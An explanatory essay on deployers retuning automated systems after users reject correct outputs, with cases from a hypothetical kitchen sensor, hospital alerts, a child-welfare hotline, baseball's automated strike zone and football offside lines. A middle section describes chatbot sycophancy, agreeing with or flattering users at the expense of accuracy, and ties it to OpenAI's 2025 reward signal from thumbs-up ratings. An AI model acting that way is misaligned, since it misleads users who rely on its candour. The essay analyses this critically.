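# When users reject correct AI decisions and deployers retune systems to please them

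## What it means for a correct decision to be rejected

Users sometimes reject a correct output from an automated system that judges, forecasts or advises. The organisation behind the system then has to decide whether to change it. This has happened in some form with baseball's strike zone, football's offside lines, rain forecasts, an immigration detention tool and ChatGPT.

An invented case is easier to analyze than any of those. A restaurant chain puts temperature sensors in its fridges and uses a program that advises cooks when to throw fish away. Its food-safety rule is to discard raw fish after two hours above 5 degrees. One evening the screen in one kitchen shows that the fridge has been at 5.3 degrees for two hours and ten minutes, with the word DISCARD below in red capitals. The cook smells the fish, notices nothing wrong, presses "ignore" and serves it. Cooks in other branches do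 the same. After a few months the chain raises the limit to 6 degrees, and the cooks stop complaining.

The chain is the *deployer*, the organisation that runs a system and decides how it behaves. Its two-hour rule is a *normative standard*, a stated rule or aim that determines whether an output is correct, whether or not anyone likes it. The cook's press of the button is an *override*, a human user's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. The chain's count of those presses is a *satisfaction signal*, which is any measure of user approval, such as ratings, thumbs up or down, return visits or complaints. Raising the limit is *retuning*, changing a deployed system's thresholds, rules, prompts or training so that its outputs differ.

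### Three senses of "correct"

The screen in the kitchen could be correct in three ways, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether the fridge was at 5.3 degrees is a question of fact. One careful comparison of the sensor with a thermometer of known precision placed beside it would settle the question.

The conclusion that the fish had to go follows from a written rule. To check it, someone needs the text of the rule, the facts of the case and, where the wording is loose, an agreed reading, for example on whether "raw fish" covers salmon that the cook packed in salt yesterday. AI companies now write rules of this kind for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI also scores its models against that document, and reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o,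 an older model, and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores measure how closely a model follows the document, not whether the document is any good.

In the third and loosest sense, the program is correct if its advice is better on average than the cook's nose, even if this particular fish was fine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) summarises the evidence for such claims, including a pooled analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. To show the same in the kitchen, the chain would need many cases that both the program and the cooks had judged, with known outcomes. If the program gave probabilities ("30% chance that this has spoiled"), the chain would also want to check its *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. These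 data are hard to get because nobody finds out whether the fish that were thrown away had spoiled.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) makes a related distinction between diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle know the truth now, and prognostic tasks, where the answer lies in the future and any forecaster, human or machine, will make mistakes. Deployers can switch from one sense of "correct" to another without noticing. For example, if a restaurant chain has shown only that its program beats cooks on average, that evidence alone doesn't justify telling a cook that a particular fish is bad.

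### Four kinds of complaint

The cook, too, could mean several things by pressing "ignore". The complaint may be about the result, because throwing away a tray of good fish costs money. It may be about how the chain reached its decision, because the sensor sits next to the fridge door and nobody asked the kitchen before setting it up. The cook may also object to the manner of the alert, which appeared in red capitals in the middle of dinner service, or to the standard itself, if the cook thinks the limit is wrong, at least for cured fish.

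Psychologists who study fairness at work have terms that fit the first three fairly well. *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) uses *distributive justice* for the perceived fairness of outcomes and *procedural justice* for the perceived fairness of how someone reached a decision, apart from its outcome. Procedural justice includes consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias and *voice*, the chance to put one's case to whoever decides. Complaints about manner cover both *interpersonal justice*, which concerns respectful treatment, and *informational justice*, which concerns truthful and adequate explanations.

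In reviewing earlier work on human decisions, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) point out in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* that people can lose by a decision and still think it just. People can also challenge a process without first proving the result wrong. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, describe how the Houston school district used a statistical model to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that this violated their right to due process, without having to show that any score was too low. The company that built the model would not release its code or method, so the teachers had no way to challenge a score meaningfully.

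The complaint about the standard has no close counterpart in the fairness literature, but legal systems have had to provide for it. In the Australian system that Lyons and colleagues describe, a judicial review considers only whether the decision-making process was lawful, and can at most send the case back to the original decision maker. A merits review considers the facts, the law and the policy, and can replace the old decision with a new one. By extension, a person might contest an algorithm's output, inputs, training data or decision rules. Lyons and colleagues also warn that individual appeals may never expose a systemic fault, such as a bias against one group. Ombudsmen look for such faults in government, and they suggest audits for algorithms.

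### What a deployer can change

The chain in the example raised the limit, but it had at least five other options. Their effects on the correctness of the output differ a good deal.

| What the deployer changes | In the kitchen | Is the output still correct by the old standard? |
|---|---|---|
| The reported fact | The screen shows 5.0 when the sensor measures 5.3 | No, it is now false |
| The rule | The limit rises from 5 to 6 degrees | Only where the old and new limits agree |
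| The margin of tolerance | The limit stays at 5, but the warning waits until 5.5 | Not between 5 and 5.5 |
| The tone | An amber light and a polite sentence replace the red capitals | Yes |
| The explanation | The screen adds a graph of the last three hours | Yes |
| Who has the last word | The head chef may keep the fish after entering a reason | The advice is; the final decision may not be |

A deployer may change something other than what users complained about. If most cooks were angry about the red capitals, the chain changed the rule when they were objecting to how the decision was presented. Changing the colour would have been cheaper and safer.

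OpenAI's Model Spec makes some of these distinctions in advance. It lets models adjust tone and style in response to implicit cues, but they should change their truthfulness or objectivity only on an explicit instruction, so that any such change is made openly. When a model's behaviour doesn't match the document, OpenAI may change either one. The company argues that a published standard helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". Someone with a complaint can then decide whether to ask for a correction or dispute the standard itself.

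Two of the options in the table that leave the advice correct also have problems. A better explanation can help a person judge a decision, but Binns and colleagues worry about explanations that make decisions seem more just by exploiting people's cognitive biases. A right of appeal does little good if the same program is used to review the decision. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithmic review would just produce the same result.

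### How disapproval reaches the people who decide

Ratings are the most direct way for users' reactions to change a model. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by having a model write responses to a prompt, scoring them, and updating the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A score used this way is called a *reward signal*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks help shape the model without a manager having to read a complaint and decide that it has merit. Staff exercise judgment mainly when they choose the signals and decide how much each should count.

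A second route is the *A/B test*, which gives two versions to different users and compares their responses. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The people who approve the launch see those results alongside other evaluations and expert testers' impressions. OpenAI also considers whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats as evidence that they find the product useful. That is plausible, though people also return to things that merely please them.

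Organizations usually track overrides on a dashboard, and hospitals have the most experience with this. Their record systems interrupt doctors and nurses with warnings, and staff dismiss most of them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1,500 such alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, over six months of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Because the dashboards didn't show why staff dismissed an alert, the team asked a panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technicians why each of the most frequently overridden alerts existed and why staff dismissed it.

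One alert that puzzled even the panel warned staff when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides had risen sharply in April 2023, but technicians found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews turned up other causes: the hospitals had just ended universal masking, and at the site with most of the overrides, the bedside nurses, many of them new, thought that policing isolation was not their job. Based on the interviews, Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended redesigning the alert, despite its sound logic, so that it went silently and only to infection-control administrators.

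Asking users for a reason when they override an alert is of limited help. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found no reason selected for 37.7% of overridden alerts. Where staff typed something in, 68% of the entries were gibberish such as "CCCC". Reasons that do make sense vary, but a dashboard counts them all simply as overrides. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which covers a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, users overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it fired. The most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which may mean they doubted the reading. Typed comments included disagreement with the recommendation and annoyance at the disruption to their work. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*,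 a review of 23 studies, lists reasons that include wrong allergy records and warnings that clinicians called irrelevant.

Written complaints are more detailed, but many people never make them. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users in which 245 had chosen not to appeal against the removal of their content. Some did not know how, and others expected no reply.

### The same complaint from two different users

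Suppose two cooks at a restaurant chain press "ignore" on a food-safety warning. One does so because the food smells fine. He is wrong, since bacteria that make people ill often have no smell. The other has found a mistake in the standard, which fails to account for salt-cured salmon keeping longer than raw fish. The central difficulty in deciding whether to retune the system is that the chain's log records both presses identically.

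The first cook may be showing *algorithm aversion*, which means choosing a human's judgment over an algorithm's although the algorithm is more accurate. Before a deployer can call its users averse, someone has to show that the algorithm is more accurate on similar cases, by a measure that matters. A low override count doesn't prove that the algorithm's decisions are good either, because users may have the opposite problem, automation bias, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as following a recommendation despite available information that it is wrong.

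A deployer that gives way to a cook who is wrong also makes a mistake. In chatbots, a version of this mistake is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Researchers define it differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false, as when a model accepts that 18 − 12 = 5, and treats exaggerated praise as a separate behaviour. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires the user to express a belief, preference or self-image, the response to move towards it, and independent judgment to suffer as a result, but it does not require a factual error. Warmth and politeness alone do not qualify. Under either definition, a kitchen chatbot would be sycophantic if it told the first cook to trust his nose, but not if it agreed with the second cook about the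 salmon after weighing the point.

Occasionally an accident lets researchers tell the two kinds of user apart. Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, gives the staff of its child-welfare hotline a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. Above a certain level of predicted risk, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn the call away. For a time after the launch in 2016, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the model, so some of the displayed scores were wrong, though often only slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Workers could also draw on the phone call and the family's records. At the time, a dashboard would have shown some of those sound decisions as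 non-compliance.

The recalculation worked because the fault was in the inputs, so the researchers could use the model itself as the standard. Finding a fault in what the model was built to predict would have required other evidence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an analysis of the same hotline in which workers' own judgment reduced the gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. Whether the smaller gap means better decisions depends on what the county wants its screening to achieve, which recalculating scores cannot determine.

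## Baseball's automated strike zone

Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, spent seven years testing a machine that judges pitches before using it in its own regular season. Tracking the ball was easier than deciding which pitches should count as strikes, which the league changed repeatedly.

### The zone in the rulebook and the zone on the field

A pitcher throws the ball to a catcher, past a batter who stands beside home plate, a flat slab in the ground. If the batter doesn't swing, an umpire behind the catcher calls the pitch a *strike* if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary region above the plate, and a *ball* if it missed. The batter is out after three strikes and gets a free walk to first base after four balls, so pitchers want a big zone and batters want a small one.

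The rulebook strike zone is a solid with the outline of home plate, which is 17 inches wide and 17 inches from front to back. Its top is level with the midpoint between the batter's shoulders and the top of his trousers, and its bottom is at the hollow beneath his kneecap. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the solid. FanGraphs' *Q: Are We Not Men? A: We Are Robo!* counts seven sides and ten corners, and points out that it is absurd to ask a person to picture this shape in mid-air and decide whether a fastball touched it.

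Umpires didn't really try to call the strike zone as written, which Blum, in *What is a strike in baseball?*, describes as an open secret of 150 years. They usually didn't call a strike when a pitch clipped only the bottom of the zone's front or the top of its back, so the zone they called was closer to an oval. Their calls also shifted with the count of balls and strikes. According to Defector (2026), everyone took for granted that an umpire would favour a batter one strike from being out and a pitcher one ball from giving up a walk.

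The league had been bringing its umpires' calls closer to the official strike zone for years. Pitcher List's *ABS, Technology, and the Precarious Balance Between Human and Machine* (2026) reports MLB figures showing that umpires got 84.1% of calls right in 2008, when pitch-by-pitch tracking began, and almost 93% in 2025. So before a computer made any calls, the zone umpires called still differed from the written one, though the gap was narrowing.

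### Seven years of redesigns

The Automated Ball-Strike System, or ABS, began in 2019 in the Atlantic League, an independent league that let MLB run experiments in its games. MLB promised "a reliable, precise, 'rule-book' strike zone" in a press release quoted by SABR, a society for baseball research. On the system's debut that July, it called a low pitch a strike. The umpire, deBrauwere, told Sports Business Daily (2019) that he would have called it a ball but understood the decision, because the top of the ball had grazed the bottom of the zone on its way down. Terdoslavich, a player and former major leaguer, was certain the pitch was low, though he also thought the system had run better than expected. The two accounts don't really conflict, because deBrauwere was describing the software's zone, while Terdoslavich meant the one he had played with all his life.

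More such calls followed, including one in the Arizona Fall League, a showcase for young players. A 5-foot-9 batter there struck out on a pitch that had looked more than a bit low, according to Baseball America's *Automated Strike Zone Whiffs At Arizona Fall League*. Baseball America's *Imperfections And All, Robo Umps Make Significant Impact* reports that Atlantic League hitters who struck out without swinging began asking the umpire whether he or the computer had made the call. They had reason to ask, because the system broke down often enough that the league needed a rule for it.

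Most of the strange strikes came from the geometry of the zone. Blum reports that the first version of ABS tested whether the ball crossed a flat rectangle at the front edge of the plate, and that MLB also tried a three-dimensional zone. A curveball is falling steeply when it arrives. In a FanGraphs example, one descending at 9.9 degrees is about an inch and a half higher at the front of the plate than at the middle, 8.5 inches further on. The ball keeps dropping on its way to the catcher, so it can brush the bottom of the front rectangle and end up in the dirt. MLB's explainer, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), says that the front-edge version did call such pitches strikes, "even though no one who watches baseball would agree".

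The solid zone did not solve the problem, because it includes the front edge and gives a breaking ball more edges to nick. The league says it dropped the solid zone because it led to inconsistent calls. A computer applying one fixed shape should be consistent, so the calls were presumably inconsistent with what the people on the field were used to.

In 2021 MLB moved the system to the Low-A Southeast, a low-level minor league. By then its stated purpose had broadened, and ABS was supposed to ensure a consistent zone and also, in the league's words, to "determine the optimal strike zone for the system" (GBH, 2021). Baseball America's *Low-A Southeast League Plans To Alter Automated Strike Zone* describes three changes from that season. MLB widened the zone by four inches, cut nearly 3.5 inches from the top, and moved the measuring plane from the front of the plate to the middle to eliminate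 strikes on breaking balls in the dirt. Mike Tauchman, an outfielder who had struck out on two pitches at his ankle under the front-edge version, told Blum he thought moving the plane was a good idea. That October, The Ringer (2021) remarked that league executives were replacing umpires as the game's human element because the executives kept redrawing the zone.

For a time the zone was 19 inches across, two more than the plate, and strikeouts surged when ABS reached Triple-A, the level just below the majors. Mike Vasil, a pitching prospect, said that at that width he got strikes in the Florida State League that he hadn't got even in college baseball. Because players felt the zone was off, MLB cut it to 17 inches for 2023, which brought it closer to the written rule.

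The top of the zone moved the most. MLB had stopped using the batter's shoulders and trousers to set the top and used a percentage of his height instead, and players reported that the zone was taller than they expected, according to Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025). By 2023 the league had lowered the top from 56% of the batter's height to 51%, or from 40.3 inches off the ground to 36.7 for a six-foot batter. In September 2023 it stopped using percentages and used cameras to fit the zone to each batter's stance, with the bottom at his back knee and the top 5.5 inches above his hips. Newsday reported that this made the zone slightly bigger. In 2024 the league went back to percentages, with the top at 53.5% (38.5 inches for a six-foot batter) and the bottom at 27%. The major leagues now use those percentages.

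The league judged the strike zone by whether its calls felt right to people. Morgan Sword, the MLB executive in charge of operations, told Blum in 2023 that the flat zone had "minimized the number of pitches that feel wrong to people". It also matched the box that fans see on television and coaches study. Sword said the exact shape and size were still in flux.

Opinions of the automated zone varied. Carlos Correa, a star batter, thought it might be unfair to hitters to call a strike on a big curveball that crossed the zone. Texas manager Bruce Bochy wanted those pitches called strikes and favoured the three-dimensional zone. Clay Holmes, who relies on a sinking pitch, noticed that a flat zone gave him less to aim at. Harrison Bader, an outfielder, liked the automated zone because it was consistent, even if it was "a little funkier". Rich Garcia, a former umpire and umpires' supervisor, treated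 the calls umpires usually make as correct and complained that ABS did not match them well.

### What full automation did to the games

In 2023 and the first two and a half months of 2024, the automated ball-strike system (ABS) called every pitch in the first three games of each Triple-A series. In the last three, a human umpire made the calls and players could appeal some of them to ABS. This gave MLB a fair comparison, because the same two teams played under both systems in the same park within the same week. Baseball America's *Triple-A Pitch Data Shows Robo Ump Strike Zone Didn’t Work As Hoped* (2024) compared the results.

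| Triple-A games | Strikes | Walks | Strikeouts | Earned runs per nine innings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, ABS calls every pitch | 60.57% | 12.30% | 22.61% | 5.18 |
| 2023, umpire with challenges | 62.40% | 10.45% | 23.87% | 4.73 |
| 2024, ABS calls every pitch | 61.37% | 11.78% | 22.81% | 5.21 |
| 2024, umpire with challenges | 61.96% | 11.01% | 23.39% | 4.86 |

Full automation produced more walks and more runs in both years. Baseball America's plots of called strikes suggest that this happened because ABS stopped calling strikes just off the edges of the plate and a little above the zone. Human umpires had called those pitches strikes, and both pitchers and hitters expected them to.

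In response to these numbers, MLB raised the top of the zone to 53.5% to get more strikes and fewer walks, and the difference in walk rates between the two formats fell from 1.85 percentage points to 0.77. The league made the move to the middle of the plate to get rid of particular strikes that looked absurd, whereas it raised the top to bring the game closer to how it thought the game should go.

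Blum's own count, from partway through the 2023 season, shouldn't be compared with the table because its baseline is 2022, when human umpires called Triple-A games. In that count, walks rose in both kinds of game, from 10.2% of batters to 12.7% under full ABS and 11.5% with challenges.

On 25 June 2024, MLB stopped using full automation in Triple-A and began using challenges in every game (Blum, 2024, *MLB will test robot umpires at 13 spring training ballparks*).

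### The challenge system

The majors adopted this format for the 2026 season. The umpire calls every pitch. The batter, the pitcher or the catcher can dispute a call by tapping his cap or helmet within about two seconds, with no help from teammates or the manager. The scoreboard then shows an animation of the pitch against that batter's zone, and the call stands or changes. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team that has run out gets one more for each extra inning.

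A review took 13.8 seconds on average in spring training in 2025. When a pitcher challenges a pitch that missed the strike zone by a lot, the display doesn't show the distance. FanGraphs suspects this is deliberate, to spare him embarrassment.

There is good evidence that players wanted this format. In May 2023 MLB surveyed Triple-A players and coaches, and 60% preferred challenges, 24% umpires alone and 16% full ABS. In a later internal poll of Triple-A players and field staff, which Michigan Public reports, 54% preferred challenges, 38% umpires alone and 8% full ABS. Commissioner Rob Manfred said that this strong preference was a key factor in the decision. Players probably prefer challenges partly because they keep some control over the result, which experiments have found makes people more willing to use an algorithm. Many players also value *pitch framing*, the catcher's skill at making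 a borderline pitch look like a strike. Full ABS would make that skill worthless, since much of it consists of getting strikes called on pitches that ABS would call balls.

The evidence that fans prefer challenges is weaker than the league suggests. In its explainer, the league claims that minor-league testing showed that fans and players clearly preferred challenges. It also reports a survey from spring training in 2025 in which 72% of fans said the challenge system had improved their experience, and 69% wanted the sport to go ahead with "full ABS", while 31% wanted to continue with human umpires. Read literally, the second result means that most fans wanted the version the league had dropped, though some may have thought "full ABS" meant the challenge system they had just watched.

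### The errors that stay

Challenges correct only a small share of bad calls. The Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) gives a regular-season total of 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 a game. Of these, 5,686 succeeded, or about 2.3 a game.

In spring training in 2025, there were 4.1 challenges a game, or 2.6% of called pitches, which implies roughly 158 called pitches a game. If umpires get 93% of them right, about 11 are wrong, and the challenge system fixes around one error in five. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from different seasons and the 93% may be based on a slightly different strike zone, but it would have to be far off for the system to be fixing most errors.

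Players let the other wrong calls stand because they are rationing their challenges, and they also may not know that a call was wrong. The players most upset by a call are not always the best judges of it. Catchers won 59% of their challenges in 2026, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), which covers the season to mid-June, also sorts challenges by how much was at stake. Players were right 46.5% of the time in the tensest situations, compared with 56.7% in fairly unimportant ones. Batters facing three balls and two strikes, when the call decides between a walk and an out, won only 36.6% of their challenges. Some of this may be wishful thinking, but some is sensible gambling, because an unused challenge is worth nothing once the game ends.

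As a way of handling complaints, the challenge format has an advantage over the restaurant kitchen's "ignore" button, which recorded sound and unsound objections identically. ABS checks each objection publicly within seconds, and a team loses a challenge when its player is wrong. But it checks the objection only against the zone that MLB has programmed, so a pitcher who thinks that zone is too small can't use a challenge to find out whether he is right.

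### The complaint that the zone shrank

Arizona pitcher Paul Sewald said in NBC Sports' *Players say MLB's robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone* that MLB had wanted a smaller zone and more people on base. In the first month of the 2026 season, batters walked in 9.8% of plate appearances, while no full season from 1955 to 2025 had exceeded 9.6%. Cold spring weather always brings extra walks, and Miami's manager, Clayton McCullough, predicted that the rate would return to its recent level by the end of the season. Batters were also swinging less, which gives pitchers more chances to miss the zone. *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* (CBS Sports, 2026) reported that they swung at 46.2% of pitches early in the season, down from between 47.2% and 47.8% in the previous five years.

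Pitchers were right that the strike zone had shrunk. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here’s How* (2026) compared called pitches to the same batters up to 25 April in 2025 and 2026, and set the edge of the zone where a pitch had an even chance of being a strike. For a six-foot batter, the zone shrank from about 454 square inches to about 439, and the drop was probably between 8 and 22 square inches. The top came down by about an inch and the bottom by about half an inch. Before the season, MLB had predicted a smaller decline, from 449 to 443 square inches in counts of two balls and two strikes.

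Most of the shrinkage came from umpires calling a different zone, not from successful challenges. FanGraphs found almost the same shrinkage when it restored every challenged call to the umpire's original decision. In 2025 umpires called strikes on 54.3% of the fastballs that passed over the plate within four inches above the new top line. In early 2026 they did so on 40.8%. Arizona's catcher, James McCann, attributed the change to the instant feedback that umpires now get. That feedback is also public. On 28 March players had six of umpire C.B. Bucknor's calls overturned in one game, and he was criticized by the crowd and on social media. ABS reverses two or three calls a night, but it seems to have changed how umpires judge all the others.

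### Accuracy given up, or a rule nobody had accepted

A critic could say that MLB promised the rulebook zone in 2019, moved the lines until players stopped complaining, and then kept the machine out of most calls altogether. The critic could also quote the league, which said at a 2026 presentation that its goal was to let players correct missed calls at important moments "in a manner that fans like" (*Everything You Need to Know About MLB's ABS Challenge System*, Sports Illustrated, 2026).

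The league's defenders can reply that the game had never accepted the rule as written. As Defector notes, reasonable people can disagree about where the hollow beneath the kneecap is. Baseball has also rewritten the definition repeatedly, including in 1950, 1963, 1969, 1988 and 1996. On this view, the text had always been a loose description, which became clear when ABS applied it literally for the first time.

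The defenders of the move to the middle of the plate have the better case. The complaint was specific and matched how umpires had called pitches for generations before the machine, and MLB did not alter the measurement of where the ball went. The drawback is that some strikes became balls. By one estimate that FanGraphs cites, about 1% of the pitches that batters let go by in 2024 would have been strikes in the solid zone but balls under ABS, only because ABS ignores the front and back of the plate. That is one or two pitches a game. Max Scherzer, one of the best pitchers of his era, learned of the difference only after a spring game in 2025, and asked whether the league now had to redefine the strike zone. The 2026 rules, as Defector quotes them, still define the zone by shoulders and kneecaps, while ABS uses percentages of the batter's height.

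The match with the television box and the wish for fewer walks explain the zone's final shape better than a hidden consensus does. If MLB had been looking for the zone that everyone already accepted, it should have ended up with something rounded, reaching from about 24% to about 56% of the batter's height, because that is what umpires called. It chose a smaller rectangle. MLB was designing its game, as it did when it lowered the pitcher's mound in 1969, rather than discovering a zone that players already had in mind. It is hard to call the choice a loss of accuracy, because no independent fact settles how high a strike should be.

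The critic's case is strongest against the challenge format. By 2026 MLB had settled on a zone and trusted its cameras enough to overrule umpires. It even lets ABS overturn calls within the system's own margin of error, roughly a sixth of an inch, without a tolerance band like the one football has tried for offside. Yet most calls that ABS could identify as wrong still stand. Extra walks can't fully justify this, because one adjustment to the top of the zone had already removed more than half of the difference, and the league could have adjusted it again. The remaining reason is mainly that players and coaches like having an umpire, including his habits and his openness to a well-framed pitch, and want a way to appeal the calls that hurt them most. That may be reason enough in a game, provided the league doesn't describe the result as the most accurate one available.

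## Football's offside lines

The Premier League, the top division of English football, kept the offside law but changed how far past the line a player can be before a video official disallows a goal. Major League Baseball, by contrast, changed the dimensions of the strike zone itself.

A player is in an offside position if, at the moment a teammate plays the ball, any part of his body that can legally score is in the opponents' half and nearer their goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent (usually the last defender in front of the goalkeeper). He commits an offence only if he then gets involved in play, for example by scoring or blocking the goalkeeper's view.

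### One-pixel lines

Assistant referees used to judge offside by eye, at full speed. In the 2019/20 season the Premier League introduced a video assistant referee (VAR), a qualified referee who watches the match on screens and advises the one on the pitch. The VAR intervenes on fouls only when there is a "clear and obvious" error, but that test doesn't apply to offside. The league's FAQ page, *VAR*, classes offside as a factual decision on which the VAR intervenes "regardless of how marginal the decision is".

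The Premier League's *How offsides are determined by VAR* explains how offside was measured. Hawk-Eye, which supplied the system, calibrated five cameras before each match and built a 3D model of every pitch, because pitches slope at the sides to drain. The video assistant referee (VAR) picked the frame in which the passer touched the ball, then placed a one-pixel-wide line by hand on the defender and another on the attacker. If the attacker's line was nearer the goal line, the goal didn't count.

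The choice of frame was much less exact than a one-pixel line looks. The cameras took 50 frames a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, so the nearest frame could be 10 milliseconds away from the moment of contact. If an attacker sprints forward while a defender steps up, and they pass each other at a relative speed of 8 metres per second, that timing error alone changes the measured gap between them by 8 centimetres.

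Many of the goals that VAR disallowed that season were offside by less than that. On Sky Sports' *Ref Watch*, the former referee Dermot Gallagher reviewed three of them and thought all three decisions were correct. Roberto Firmino's armpit was millimetres offside for Liverpool at Aston Villa. Norwich's Teemu Pukki was off by "fractions". Sheffield United lost an equaliser at Tottenham because of John Lundstram's big toe, after a check of nearly four minutes. Gallagher reckoned that the five offsides on the weekend of Pukki's disallowed goal added up to less than a foot. Supporters in a survey from the same season gave VAR an average of 4 out of 10.

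### How the lines got thicker

Later that season the league showed its clubs what lines of 10, 15 and 20 centimetres would look like. With 10 centimetres of leeway, nine of the 25 goals that VAR had disallowed for offside would have stood. Gallagher thought the league couldn't act without the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game. But David Elleray, IFAB's technical director, said its protocols didn't mention the width of the lines and each competition could decide for itself, according to 90min's *IFAB Confirm Premier League Can Change Thickness of Lines*.

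In March 2021 the league surveyed its clubs about VAR. That June, according to Sky Sports' *Premier League VAR to use 'thicker lines' for offside calls next season*, Mike Riley, who ran the referees' body PGMOL, presented the change at the league's annual meeting and the clubs agreed to it. The clubs complaining about the system also owned its deployer, because they are the league's shareholders.

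The new procedure began in 2021/22 and kept all the old steps:

1. The VAR picks the frame in which the passer touches the ball.
2. He places the one-pixel lines, first on the defender and then on the attacker.
3. He puts the thicker lines used for broadcast on top of them.
4. If the thick lines overlap, he rules the attacker onside, even if the thin lines put him ahead.

In the Premier League's *What's new in 2021/22* (2021), Riley said that this gave back to the game "20 goals that were disallowed last season". That is about one goal every 19 matches in a 380-match season. On the opening weekend, Bruno Fernandes completed a hat-trick for Manchester United against Leeds with a goal that would have been offside under the thin lines. Gallagher told Sky Sports that "everyone except Leeds fans" would want it to stand.

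Soon afterwards Newcastle's Callum Wilson won a penalty against Aston Villa but lost it because his toes were offside. Nicholson complained in *Thicker and blurred lines are just the start of VAR’s demise* that the lines were evidently not thick enough, and that nobody had told the public how thick they were.

### Five centimetres, with better cameras

On 12 April 2025 the Premier League replaced most of the manual drawing with semi-automated tracking. Up to 30 cameras, several of which record 100 frames a second, follow the ball and up to 10,000 surface points on each player. Software suggests the moment of the kick and places the lines, and the VAR checks and approves the result. According to the league's *Semi-automated offside technology*, close calls would take about 30 seconds less, and the thicker lines would stay for consistency.

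The BBC's *Why VAR offside images are not always what they seem* puts the tolerance at 5 centimetres, effectively the width of the green line in the league's graphics. Every other competition judges offside to the millimetre. The Champions League, Europe's main club tournament, also had a tolerance but dropped it when it adopted tracking, according to Planet Football's *Why was Florian Wirtz’s ‘offside’ goal for Liverpool vs. Fulham allowed* (2026).

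The tolerance still applies in the 2026/27 season. In the second round of matches, a Newcastle goal against Tottenham stood although the offside decision on one player, Dedic, was very close. The Premier League (2026) reported that its review panel backed the decision 5–0 because the margin fell within the thicker lines. In October 2026 the league told supporters' groups that it was the only competition using the thicker lines, according to Newcastle United Supporters Trust's *FSA x ProRef Meeting at Premier League HQ 26th October 2026* (2026).

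The tolerance doesn't seem to address supporters' larger complaint. In the Trust's own summer survey, 95% were dissatisfied with how long decisions took and 67% with their accuracy. The survey covered only one club's fans, but thicker lines can't save time, because someone still has to measure whether they overlap. The average VAR delay was 28 seconds in 2024/25, 38 the next season and 37 so far in 2026/27. Those averages cover every kind of review, so tracking may have sped up offside calls, but any time it saved didn't bring the overall delay down.

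### What the tolerance costs

Suppose the system can misjudge the gap between attacker and defender by up to 5 centimetres in either direction, and the VAR gives offside only when the measured margin is more than 5 centimetres. The system can then measure an onside player as at most 5 centimetres offside, so the VAR never disallows his goal. It may measure a player who is 9 centimetres offside as only 4 centimetres offside, in which case his goal stands. If a player is more than 10 centimetres offside, the measured margin is always more than 5 centimetres and the VAR always disallows the goal.

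| Attacker's true position | No tolerance | Tolerance of 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Onside by more than 5 cm | Goal stands | Goal stands |
| Onside by up to 5 cm | Could go either way | Goal stands |
| Offside by up to 5 cm | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Offside by 5 to 10 cm | No goal | Could go either way |
| Offside by more than 10 cm | No goal | No goal |

The band of uncertain cases is 10 centimetres wide in both columns, but the tolerance moves it so that every mistake favours the attacker.

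The tolerance also produces more mistakes. Suppose 120 attackers score from positions spread evenly between 5 centimetres onside and 10 centimetres offside, and every measurement error up to 5 centimetres is equally likely. With no tolerance, the VAR wrongly disallows about 10 goals and wrongly allows about 10. With the tolerance, he wrongly disallows none and wrongly allows about 40, which is three more offside goals for each onside goal saved.

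On these assumptions, the trade is reasonable if disallowing a good goal is more than three times as bad as allowing a bad one. The effect on the score can't justify that ratio, because a wrongly allowed goal hurts the team that concedes it as much as a wrongly disallowed goal hurts the team that scored. The case has to rest on a burden of proof, meaning that officials shouldn't cancel a goal unless they are sure. That position is respectable and older than VAR, since Elleray says that assistant referees were always told to give the attacking side the benefit of the doubt.

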